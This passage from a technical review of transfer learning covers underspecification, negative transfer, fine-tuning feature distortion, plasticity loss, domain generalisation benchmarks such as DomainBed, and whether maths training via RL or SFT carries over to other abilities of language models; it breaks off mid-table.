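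One remedy is to train several copies and test each one under the conditions that matter, such as images from the new camera. D'Amour and colleagues call these stress tests. They help only with the shifts they cover. Among the 50 image networks, performance on one kind of corrupted image only weakly predicted performance on another, so a copy that engineers choose for handling blur well may be no better than average with low contrast.

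These experiments date from 2020. Current models train on much more varied data, which should rule out some of the bad solutions, but probably not all of them. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that underspecification may account for a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow.

### Negative transfer

With shortcuts and underspecification, the source may still be helping, just less than people hoped. In negative transfer, it does harm. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, measure the harm with a simple difference:

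negative transfer gap = target error with the source − target error without the source

A positive gap means that the source did harm, provided both runs use the same algorithm. If the algorithms differ, the choice of algorithm could be the cause of the worse result. Comparing the best possible method with the source to the best possible method without it also wouldn't work, because the best method could always ignore the source, which would make negative transfer impossible by definition.

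Wang and colleagues measured the gap for 31 kinds of everyday object, using Amazon product photographs as the source and photographs from a high-quality camera as the target. They used a well-known algorithm that gives source and target features the same distribution, the approach whose failures Zhao and colleagues analysed. To make the source less useful, they randomly distorted a share of its images and, separately, gave the same share random labels. They also varied how many target training images had labels. The runs with and without the Amazon photographs both started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, so the gap reflects only the effect of those photographs.

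| Target training images with labels | Clean source | 30% corrupted | 70% corrupted | 90% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | +1.2 | +18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | +6.5 | +8.9 | +28.4 |
| 50% | +4.6 | +12.1 | +18.8 | +23.2 |

The numbers are percentage points. A worse source usually does more harm. The amount of labelled target data matters just as much, because it determines how well the network can do without the source. With labels on half of the target training images, even the clean Amazon photographs made the network worse.

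In the top row, where there were no target labels, transfer was always positive because the baseline was guessing among 31 objects. With 90% of the source corrupted, the network's accuracy was only 12.9%, which is too low to be useful but still counts as positive transfer because guessing gives about 3%.

Conflicting labels seem to do more damage than unfamiliar images. In another pair of tasks, the source was webcam photographs and the target was again photographs from the high-quality camera, with labels on 30% of the training images. When Wang and colleagues distorted every source image but left the labels correct, the source improved accuracy by 6.5 points. When they corrupted 90% of the images and 90% of the labels, the source reduced accuracy by 8.2 points. This fits the theory, since wrong labels raise λ.

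Algorithms that are better at matching source and target features tended to be hurt more by a bad source, possibly because they matched features that didn't correspond. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) adds that transfer may also fail because the source model is overfitted or underfitted, or because the target data is noisy or changes over time.

With the clean Amazon photographs as the source and labels on half of the target images, the network reached 84.5%, compared with about 89% without the photographs. Engineers have to train the network both ways to discover such a gap. As Zhang and colleagues point out, they can't compute it if the target has no labels, which is when people most want to use a source.

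Wang and colleagues' remedy is to reweight the source examples, taking their labels into account. They train a second network to estimate the probability, D, that an image and its label together came from the target, and give each source example a weight of D ÷ (1 − D). An example with D = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with D = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.11. In the worst case in the table, this raised accuracy from 51.3% to 80.6%, slightly above the accuracy from target data alone. With a clean source and the same number of target labels, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 89.0%.

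The method gained almost nothing when the target had no labels (0.1 points on average for the Amazon task), because the second network then can't learn which labels go with which target images. Random labels are also fairly easy to filter out. Real tasks may disagree in more systematic ways, and it's unclear how well the method would work in those cases.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed about fifty methods for dealing with negative transfer and found only a few that come with a guarantee. One of these, for adapting face detectors, guarantees that the adapted detector is no worse than the original source detector. It could still show negative transfer under Wang and colleagues' definition, which compares it with a detector trained only on the target data, because that detector might be better than both.

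### How fine-tuning damages good features

Fine-tuning usually starts with a new output layer whose weights are random or all zero. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that this initialization can damage the pre-trained features.

A made-up case is small enough to follow by hand. Each input is a pair of numbers, and the correct answer is their sum. The pre-trained part of the network computes one feature:

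feature = b₁ × (first number) + b₂ × (second number)

Pre-training has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature is exactly right. The output layer multiplies the feature by a weight v, which should be 1 but starts at 0. The second number is 0 in all the fine-tuning data.

1. At first the network outputs 0 for every input, so its answer for (1, 0) is wrong by 1.
2. Fine-tuning corrects this by increasing both v and b₁. It leaves b₂ at 1, because b₂ has no effect on any training example.
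3. Training stops when v × b₁ = 1, since every training answer is then correct. With very small steps, this happens at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27.
4. For the new input (0, 1), the network outputs v × b₂ ≈ 0.79. The correct answer is 1.

If v had started at 2, the network would have output about 1.82 for the same input after training. If the engineers had frozen the feature and trained only v, v would have reached 1 and the network would have given correct answers everywhere. Fine-tuning after that would have changed nothing, because there would have been no errors left to correct.

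The same thing happens in a large network. The random output layer produces large errors, which change the features of inputs that resemble the training data much more than those of other inputs. The output layer then adjusts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues proved this for a simplified network with two linear layers.

They then compared three ways of adapting good pre-trained networks. Their experiments covered six image datasets for in-distribution accuracy and ten distribution shifts.

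| Training method | Average in-distribution accuracy | Average out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all layers from a random output layer | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the output layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the output layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning does better than training only the output layer when the test data resemble the training data, but considerably worse when they don't. Training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network gives the best average across both kinds of test. The methods differed most when networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy, training only the output layer 79.7%, and the two-step method 80.7%.

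Kumar and colleagues also checked whether distorted features were the cause. On one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images about 13% further than those of out-of-distribution images, a modest difference in the predicted direction. The two-step method moved both sets of features roughly 20 times less. Overfitting late in training doesn't seem to be the explanation, because fine-tuning still did worse on average than training only the output layer (61.3% against 67.1%) when the researchers used out-of-distribution data to choose when to stop.

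The damage occurs only when the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large. With a weaker pre-trained network, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted animal photographs, while training only the output layer scored 66%. On a test set that closely copied the training data, fine-tuning scored 92.3%, training only the output layer 82.7%, and the two-step method 93.5%. The two-step method did clearly worse than ordinary fine-tuning only on satellite images from the same region as the training data, 51.8% to 56.5%. The theory supports it less well than the experiments do, because the proof that it avoids distortion assumes perfect features. Still, it takes about as much computing power as ordinary fine-tuning, so it seems like a sensible default when the inputs are likely to change.

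Another remedy is to average the network's weights before and after fine-tuning:

new weight = (1 − α) × (weight before) + α × (weight after)

An α of 0 gives the original network and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned one. A value in between is meant to keep most of the original's robustness and most of the gain on the target. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging reduced the trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Kumar and colleagues cite this result and thought averaging could be promising for their own datasets, but they didn't measure the gain there. Averaging also requires a network that can do the target task to some extent before fine-tuning, such as CLIP, which can match images to written labels it hasn't trained on. Engineers who give a photograph classifier a random new output layer for eye disease would have to train that layer first.

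### Forgetting old tasks and losing the ability to learn new ones

Fine-tuning can also cause catastrophic forgetting. The usual explanation is that a network uses many of the same weights for different tasks. When it trains on a new task, the updates depend only on errors on the new data, so nothing penalizes changes to weights that an old task needs. This can happen even when the network has room for all the tasks, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment with rotated digits showed. Forgetting matters for transfer because the lost features might have helped with a later task.

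Mixing old examples into the new training data restores the missing penalty, if engineers still have those examples. A more drastic option is to train a new network from scratch on all the data, old and new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, describe this as the most common strategy when there is a lot of new data, and note that each retraining of a large language model can cost millions of dollars. The type of training may also matter. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts as it makes them, causes less forgetting. This claim is relevant to choosing how to train language models on mathematics.

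A network can also lose plasticity, which means it becomes worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers its old tasks. To measure this, Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two ImageNet classes apart, such as cats and houses. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers. This happened with many architectures and training settings.

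In a second experiment, they trained a network on five classes of small photographs, then added five more at a time until there were 100. They kept training it on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain the results. At each stage, they compared the network with a fresh one trained on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first but began to reduce accuracy after about 40 classes, and by the end the network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one. This is negative transfer by Wang and colleagues' definition, even though the earlier classes were ordinary photographs from the same dataset.

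More and more units in the networks became almost permanently inactive, and the rest became less varied. Weights also grew in many of the experiments. Any remedy therefore has to keep the weights small, keep the units varied, or both. L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, let networks keep improving over at least 5,000 of the two-class tasks. It is not always enough, because the network that fell behind with 100 classes was already using it. Some popular techniques, including dropout and the Adam optimiser, made the problem worse.

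Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at every step. It completely removed the loss of learning ability in the experiment with 100 classes. It also worked well on a simulated walking robot, but the results there depended heavily on the exact settings unless it was combined with some L2 regularisation.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether language models also lose plasticity. They trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

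Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, but the decline started later in larger models. The two smallest, with 5 and 12 million parameters, got worse right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters didn't start getting worse until after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. The largest, with 314 million, improved its score on Vietnamese by more than 1.5% before the trend reversed. The delay grew more slowly than model size, so doubling the number of parameters less than doubles the delay. The problem also appeared when the languages stayed mixed throughout, so it doesn't require abrupt changes of language.

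These effects are real but small, and they were measured in models far smaller than current commercial ones. The baseline was also the same model after its first cycle, so a model that has lost some plasticity by this measure may still learn Vietnamese much faster than one starting from random weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues couldn't identify a single cause or a fix for language models, and concluded that size alone is unlikely to prevent the problem.

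Related evidence comes from ordinary pre-training, which doesn't involve a series of tasks. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that models of several sizes and architectures became harder to adapt when pre-trained for too long. The paper's theoretical analysis implies that the effect is worst when the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks are poorly matched, and may then be unavoidable even if engineers limit how far fine-tuning can move the weights. It is still unclear how much the effect depends on the pre-training data or the optimiser. But a hospital choosing between two versions of a pre-trained model can't assume that the one with more training will be the better starting point.

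## Methods designed to produce transfer, and how they fared in fair tests

Researchers have designed training methods to prevent several of these failures. Domain-adversarial training removes features that differ between source and target. Invariant risk minimisation is meant to remove shortcuts, and meta-learning is used to find starting weights that adapt quickly. Broad pre-training relies on a source so large and varied that the network has learned most of the features it will need. The first two methods beat ordinary training in the papers that introduced them, but much of the advantage disappeared when researchers used an equally good network for ordinary training and tuned it as carefully.

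### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, set out to shrink the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. Their method needs labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. The network has a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier, which guesses whether an input came from the source or the target. Each training step goes like this:

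1. The feature extractor computes features for a mixture of source and target inputs.
2. The label predictor predicts labels for the source inputs, and the domain classifier guesses where every input came from.
3. Training adjusts both of these parts to reduce their own errors.
4. Training adjusts the feature extractor to reduce label errors and increase the domain classifier's errors.

The fourth step uses this gradient, where k sets how much the domain matters:

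feature gradient = label gradient − k × domain gradient

Suppose increasing a weight lowers the label loss at a rate of 0.2 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary training would increase the weight. With k = 1, the combined gradient is −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3, so training decreases the weight, because it helps the domain classifier more than the label predictor.

Ganin and colleagues tested a small domain-adversarial network on Amazon reviews of four kinds of product, using one kind as the source and another as the target. It beat an ordinary network on nine of the twelve pairs, tied on one and lost on two, but its average accuracy was only slightly higher (76.3% against 76.1%). They then gave both networks better features, from an algorithm that learns without labels to rebuild reviews from corrupted copies. Average accuracy rose to 81.3% with domain-adversarial training and 80.3% without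 it.

Better features improved the ordinary network by about four points, far more than domain-adversarial training did. They also made the source and target easier to tell apart, which that training is supposed to prevent. This doesn't contradict the bound, since a large distance doesn't imply a large error. But it suggests that matching features is often not the most useful approach, and Zhao and colleagues proved that it can be harmful.

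### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs labelled data from several source environments but no target data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the method with photographs of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly in deserts. A classifier can do well on these photographs by using the landscape, then fail on a cow at the beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between grass and cows varies between the two sets, while the link between a cow's shape and the label stays the same. Researchers lose this information when they shuffle the sets together.

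Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a model to use features for which the same output layer is best in every environment. In a numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a model predicts Y from one of Y's causes and one of Y's effects, in two environments with different amounts of noise.

| | Best multiplier, environment 1 | Best multiplier, environment 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
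| Predict from the cause | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| Predict from the effect | 0.952 | 0.976 | about 1 in both |

Ordinary training relies mostly on the effect because predicting Y from it gives much lower error. If something later changes the effect without changing Y, as a broken sensor would, the model's error can grow without limit. IRM uses the cause because the cause's multiplier is the same in both environments.

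Finding the best output layer for every environment at every step would be expensive. The practical version therefore multiplies the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and checks whether a slightly different w would reduce the error:

loss = sum over environments of [ error + k × (slope of the error at w = 1)² ]

A model that uses the effect with a compromise multiplier of 0.96 is slightly too high in the first environment and slightly too low in the second. The slopes are not zero, so the model incurs a penalty. Setting k = 0 gives ordinary training.

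IRM recovered the right multipliers more accurately than ordinary training in all eight variants of this simulated data that Arjovsky and colleagues tried. They also built an image task, Colored MNIST, in which a network classifies handwritten digits as below 5 or not. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and its colour predicts the label correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

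IRM is not easy to reuse, even on quite similar problems. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a test of the original IRM code on another coloured-digit task. IRM did no better than ordinary training under either of two ways of dividing the data into environments, while converting the images to greyscale worked perfectly.

### Meta-learning

Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn the next one from a few examples. The best-known method, MAML, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for good starting weights. It copies the starting weights, trains the copy on one task for a few steps, and measures the copy's error on fresh examples from that task. It repeats this for other tasks, then changes the starting weights to reduce the copies' errors.

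In a made-up case, a model has a single weight w. Task A has the loss w², and task B has the loss 4(w − 10)². Adaptation is one gradient step with a step size of 0.1.

| Starting weight | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (best for ordinary training) | 80 | 41.6 |
| 2 (best for meta-learning) | 260 | 12.8 |

Task B has a steeper loss, so one step moves the weight most of the way to B's optimum. Meta-learning can therefore start closer to A's optimum, which makes it perform much worse before the step but much better after it.

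Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues found in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) that most of MAML's benefit came from features the network already had, rather than from quickly changing those features for each new task. When they froze everything except the output layer during adaptation, accuracy on standard image tasks with few examples stayed almost the same. Those tests drew their new classes from the same dataset as the old ones, where old features are most likely to be enough. Still, the result makes meta-learning look a lot like pre-training followed by training a new output layer.

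### The DomainBed comparison

In domain generalisation, a model trains on several source domains and is then tested on a new one, without having seen any data from it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for this problem. Both researchers had also worked on invariant risk minimisation (IRM), so they had no obvious reason to favour ordinary training.

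Their software, DomainBed, covers seven image datasets. Two use altered handwritten digits. The other five include PACS, which has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and TerraIncognita, which has wildlife photographs from different locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time and trained on the rest. They gave every method the same architecture and image augmentation, and 20 random choices of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

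Average accuracy on the hidden domains depended on how they chose among the 20 settings:

| Method | Chosen on pooled source data | Chosen by leaving out one source domain at a time | Chosen on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Meta-learning (MLDG) | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
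| Best of the eight methods | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever rule was used to choose settings. Some methods gained more on individual datasets. With settings chosen on pooled source data, Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, gained 1.5 points on photographs and drawings of office and household objects but lost 1.6 points on another dataset, DomainNet.

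Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, for one digit dataset, more training data. They don't claim to refute the earlier work, since the special methods might also improve with further changes. But many of the earlier gains could have come from comparing a well-tuned new method with a weak baseline.

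The comparison is less informative about the original forms of two of the methods. Domain-adversarial training had no target inputs, so it could only make the source domains look like one another. MLDG, which applies the idea behind MAML to unseen domains, had no target examples to adapt to.

### Why choosing settings is part of the problem

Every method has settings, such as the weight k on a penalty. Engineers normally choose them by testing on held-out data, but here they have none from the target. In Colored MNIST, a network that uses colour scores about 85% on held-out data from the two original training environments, while one that uses shape scores 75%. Even if IRM produces the shape network, engineers who choose by source accuracy will discard it for the colour network, which scores 10% on the target.

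The DomainBed results fit this explanation. When the hidden environment is one of the other two, colour is a poor guide in the pooled training data, so an ordinary network should learn shape and score about 75%. The average over all three environments would be (75 + 75 + 10) ÷ 3, or about 53%. With settings chosen on pooled source data, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on target data, IRM rose to 70.2% and ordinary training only to 58.5%. IRM could find much better networks, but nobody could have identified them from the source data.

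Each rule for choosing a method's settings assumes something about the target. Testing on pooled source data assumes the target resembles the sources, while leaving out one source domain at a time assumes the target differs from the sources in roughly the way they differ from each other. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

Ganin and colleagues gave a rule for choosing settings that uses unlabelled target inputs. They train a model on the source, use it to label the target inputs, and then train a second model on those guessed labels. They keep the settings for which the second model makes the fewest errors on held-out source labels. This rule can't detect a change in how inputs should be labelled. For the email user with opposite tastes in spam, the first model would label emails as the old users did, and the second would recover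 the old users' labels perfectly, even though every label given to the new user's emails was wrong.

In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tried to design a better rule for choosing settings. The rule takes the 16 of 64 settings that perform best on pooled source data. It then leaves out each source domain in turn and picks the setting with the highest score, which is the average accuracy minus the standard deviation. Accuracies of 80%, 80% and 50% give a score of about 56, while 70%, 70% and 67% give about 68, so the rule favors consistent settings.

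Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets and fixed it before testing it on two others, which together have 14 target domains. It beat the simple pooled rule by 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. It did better on five targets and worse on nine, with differences ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. The study is small and used short training runs, and it doesn't show that the two rules are equally good. The rule did find settings that were more consistent across the sources, but this didn't reliably help on the target.

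### Robust at one level of shift, fragile at the next

DomainBed tests each new domain at a single strength. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, varied the strength by adding more and more random noise to images of digits. They trained networks in the ordinary way and with over 20 special methods, using clean images and images with very slight noise. For each method, they took the three networks that did best at a noise level of 0.32 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) and tested them at slightly higher levels.

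| Network and method | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network, IRM | 78.7% | 57.6% | 38.0% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, IRM | 95.7% | 82.4% | 56.6% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

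With the larger network, ordinary training and spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs, were within half a point of each other at the first noise level. Two levels later they were about 22 points apart, though the exact gap is uncertain because the results for ordinary training varied a lot at that level. An engineer with only mildly noisy images would have had no good reason to choose one over the other. A method's ranking may not carry over to another architecture either, since mixup was much better than ordinary training in the small network and much worse in the large one.

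Li and colleagues looked at which parts of digit images the networks used. Networks trained in the ordinary way relied on small local details, which noise destroys quickly, while those produced by a more robust method relied on the digit's overall shape. Both kinds were highly accurate on clean images. Training on more noise levels reduced the problem but did not solve it. Training on strongly shifted images sometimes protected a network against every milder shift, but on other tasks it helped little or even reduced accuracy under milder shifts.

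These are simple images, but the researchers found a similar pattern in small colour photographs they had altered to look as if taken in low light. A good score on one new domain is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on a domain that differs slightly more.

### What defenders of the methods reply

One reply is that the benchmarks test the wrong thing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask why anyone should expect a network that has seen only realistic photographs to recognise cartoons, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more useful test. They also note that Colored MNIST is their only dataset in which the link between images and labels changes across domains. IRM was designed for that kind of change, and it had a large advantage on Colored MNIST when settings were chosen on target data. On the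 other six datasets, it averaged 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training.

This seems right but incomplete. The comparison shows that IRM isn't a good general-purpose replacement for ordinary training, though it doesn't show that IRM is useless against shortcuts. Engineers often need a general-purpose method because they don't know which kind of shift they will face.

Others argue that the methods had too few environments to learn from. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, features that are invariant in the training environments are invariant everywhere, if the environments are varied enough and number more than

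d − r + d ÷ r

where d is the number of input features and r is the number of independent features that the model keeps. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features before its output layer. If half of them were worth keeping, the formula would require more than 1,026 environments, while several DomainBed datasets have only three for training. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic, and two environments were often enough in their experiments. Nor can a lack of environments explain everything, since IRM did well on Colored MNIST with two, once the settings were right. The proof for the practical version also covers only a special linear family of environments, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes, so more environments might not be enough for a deep network.

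Average accuracy may also be the wrong score. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives the example of two models. One is wrong 30% of the time in every domain, and the other is never wrong in half of the domains but wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second because its average error is lower, at 25%. A hospital group might well prefer the first, because its error rate would be no higher than 30% at any hospital.

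Some researchers reject the ban on target data. *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that practitioners will probably check a model on at least a little target data before deploying it. That is a fair point about practice, but engineers who have labelled target examples can also train on them, so the baseline should be ordinary training that includes those examples.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still test new methods on largely the same datasets, but they differ in how they choose models and settings. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses five of DomainBed's datasets, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, and settings chosen on source data. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) chooses models on target data, which the paper compares to consulting an oracle. *Moment Alignment* also chooses models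 on target data for its main results, and tries 5 settings per method instead of the recommended 20. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026), whose experiments include CLIP networks, uses one configuration, chosen on PACS, for every dataset, because heavy tuning can bias these benchmarks.

Scores from these papers are hard to compare. In DomainBed, choosing settings on target data raised the score of ordinary training by 1.9 points, more than any special method improved on ordinary training on average. If a new method scores two points higher than one in an older paper, it may be no better unless both papers chose settings by the same rule. Using one configuration everywhere seems like a good habit because it leaves less room for lucky tuning.

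### Does broad pre-training transfer, or does it make fewer tasks new?

Broad pre-training is simpler because it needs no penalty on features that reveal the domain and no division of the data into environments. Engineers collect a huge and varied dataset, train a network to predict labels, captions or missing parts of the data, and then fine-tune it on the target task. Wu and He class fine-tuning as model-level transfer because the user needs only the trained network, not the source data.

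Pre-training is also part of the baseline in most of these comparisons. The networks in DomainBed's photograph tests had already trained on ImageNet, so those tests measured whether a special method adds anything to pre-training, and mostly it didn't. There is much better evidence for pre-training itself, such as the large average gain that Zhai and colleagues measured.

The sceptical argument is that scale makes fewer tasks new, rather than making networks better at handling new tasks. A network that has seen sketches, X-rays and satellite images during pre-training doesn't need to generalise to them from photographs. On Pan and Yang's definition, if the source already contains the target's inputs and labels in the right form, using the network on the target is closer to ordinary machine learning than to transfer.

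Researchers can separate transfer from the benefit of having seen similar data by removing anything that resembles the target from the pre-training data. Suppose a network scores 50% from scratch, 70% after pre-training without similar data, and 80% after pre-training on everything. Then 20 points of the 30-point gain come from transfer and 10 from having seen similar data. The comparison is only fair if the two pre-training sets are the same size.

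The evidence so far suggests that both effects are real. Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that some of CLIP's skill with sketches and paintings came from having seen similar images in training. The variety of its training data also helped it with styles it had not seen. Training on ImageNet's photographs helped even with chest X-rays.

The distinction matters a great deal for unusual tasks but hardly matters when the pre-training data cover the task well, because the network then works either way. On unusual tasks, a good score after fine-tuning doesn't show that the network is robust. Li and colleagues found that CLIP models could adapt to many novel tasks, sometimes with nearly perfect accuracy on data like the fine-tuning data. But even a very mild shift of a kind that was rare in pre-training could reduce CLIP's accuracy more than it reduced the accuracy of networks trained from scratch.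 Training CLIP further on the shift made it much more robust, but this again required data from the conditions it would face.

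## Whether training on mathematics improves language models at other tasks

Pre-training covers so much text that few tasks are entirely new to a language model. Developers usually train the model further, often on mathematics, because a program can check the answers, which makes it easy to reward correct ones. They hope the model will learn to reason better in general, and so improve at programming or medicine too, but it may lose other abilities instead.

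In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions, which usually come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own solutions, and training rewards the correct ones. In GRPO, a common form of RL for language models, the model writes several solutions to each problem, often 16, and each solution gets a score:

score = (its reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

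Suppose a correct solution earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to reward, so RL mostly strengthens what the model can already do some of the time.

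Researchers often summarize the difference between the methods as "RL transfers, SFT forgets". The evidence that SFT causes forgetting is stronger than the evidence that RL produces transfer, and both claims need qualifying.

### One base model, two training methods

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the methods on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They trained copies of it on about 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for correct final answers. Two others learned by SFT from correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B can reason at length before answering or answer more directly, and each SFT copy imitated one of these modes.

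The researchers then ran four tests in mathematics, four in other kinds of reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams) and four that they class as non-reasoning. The last group covers questions about a passage, common sense about time, following instructions and spotting made-up claims. These averages are recalculated from the individual scores, because two of the printed averages don't match them:

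| Average score | Before training | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, direct answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on all eight tests outside mathematics, though by less than a point on following instructions. The copy that imitated long reasoning raised its science score from 42.6 to 55.9, but its programming score fell from 29.7 to 21.9. It also got worse on all four non-reasoning tests.

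Huan and colleagues suggest that SFT changed the model more than the task required. They used KL divergence to measure how far each copy's next-word probabilities had moved from the original model's. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence was 0.283 for the SFT copy trained on direct answers and 0.019 for the RL copy. This fits the argument in *RL's Razor* that a model forgets less when it learns from its own attempts, because those attempts are already fairly likely under the original model.

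The training settings may also have contributed. The SFT runs used a learning rate 50 times as high as the RL run's, and a lower rate might have changed the model less. SFT also trained the model to copy a teacher's whole solutions, while RL used only the final answers.

### How the Transferability Index can mislead

To compare models that gained different amounts in mathematics, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index. They first calculate the relative gain on each test:

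relative gain = (score after − score before) ÷ score before

They average these gains within each group of tests, then divide:

index = 100 × average gain on the other group ÷ average gain in mathematics

If the model improved at mathematics, an index above 0 means positive transfer. An index of 50 means the average relative gain on other tasks was half as large as in mathematics.

The SFT copy trained on direct answers got worse on two of the four tests of other reasoning, yet its index there is +741.5, by far the highest. Its score fell 21% in programming and 7% in medicine, but rose 14% in science and 548% in planning, where it went from 10.7 to 69.3. These changes average about 134%. The index is so high because it divides that average by the model's average gain in mathematics, which was only 18% (from changes of 23%, 40%, 28% and −19%).

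For the other two copies, the printed indices on other reasoning don't match the printed scores. The paper gives 68.6 for SFT on long reasoning and 79.6 for RL, but the scores give 85.7 and 83.9, which puts SFT slightly ahead. Leaving out the planning test changes the picture completely:

| Index on other reasoning | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, direct answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculated, all four tests | 85.7 | 741.5 | 83.9 |
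| Recalculated, without planning | −0.5 | −25 | 15 |

The RL copy is now the only one with a positive index. But the planning result is itself doubtful, because the same base model scored 54.3 on the same benchmark in a later study that used a different testing procedure. The original score of 10.7 may be low partly because the model gave answers in the wrong format. If so, the large gains on this test come partly from learning how to present an answer.

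The index can also make the less damaged model look worse. On non-reasoning tests, the copy trained on direct answers averaged 29.0 and the copy trained on long reasoning averaged 21.1. Yet the first copy's index is −250 and the second's is −41, because the index divides each copy's losses by its gain in mathematics, and the first copy gained much less. Anyone who uses the index should therefore report the scores next to it, as with relative transfer performance.

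### The audit of open models

Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 open models, and they give indices for 15 reasoning models, all but one of which other developers had trained. All nine SFT models have a negative index on non-reasoning tests. Five of the six RL models have a positive one. This looks like strong support for RL, but the average scores are much less tidy:

| Model | Method | Non-reasoning average before | After | Printed index |
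|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL | RL | 17.7 | 17.7 | +104.5 |
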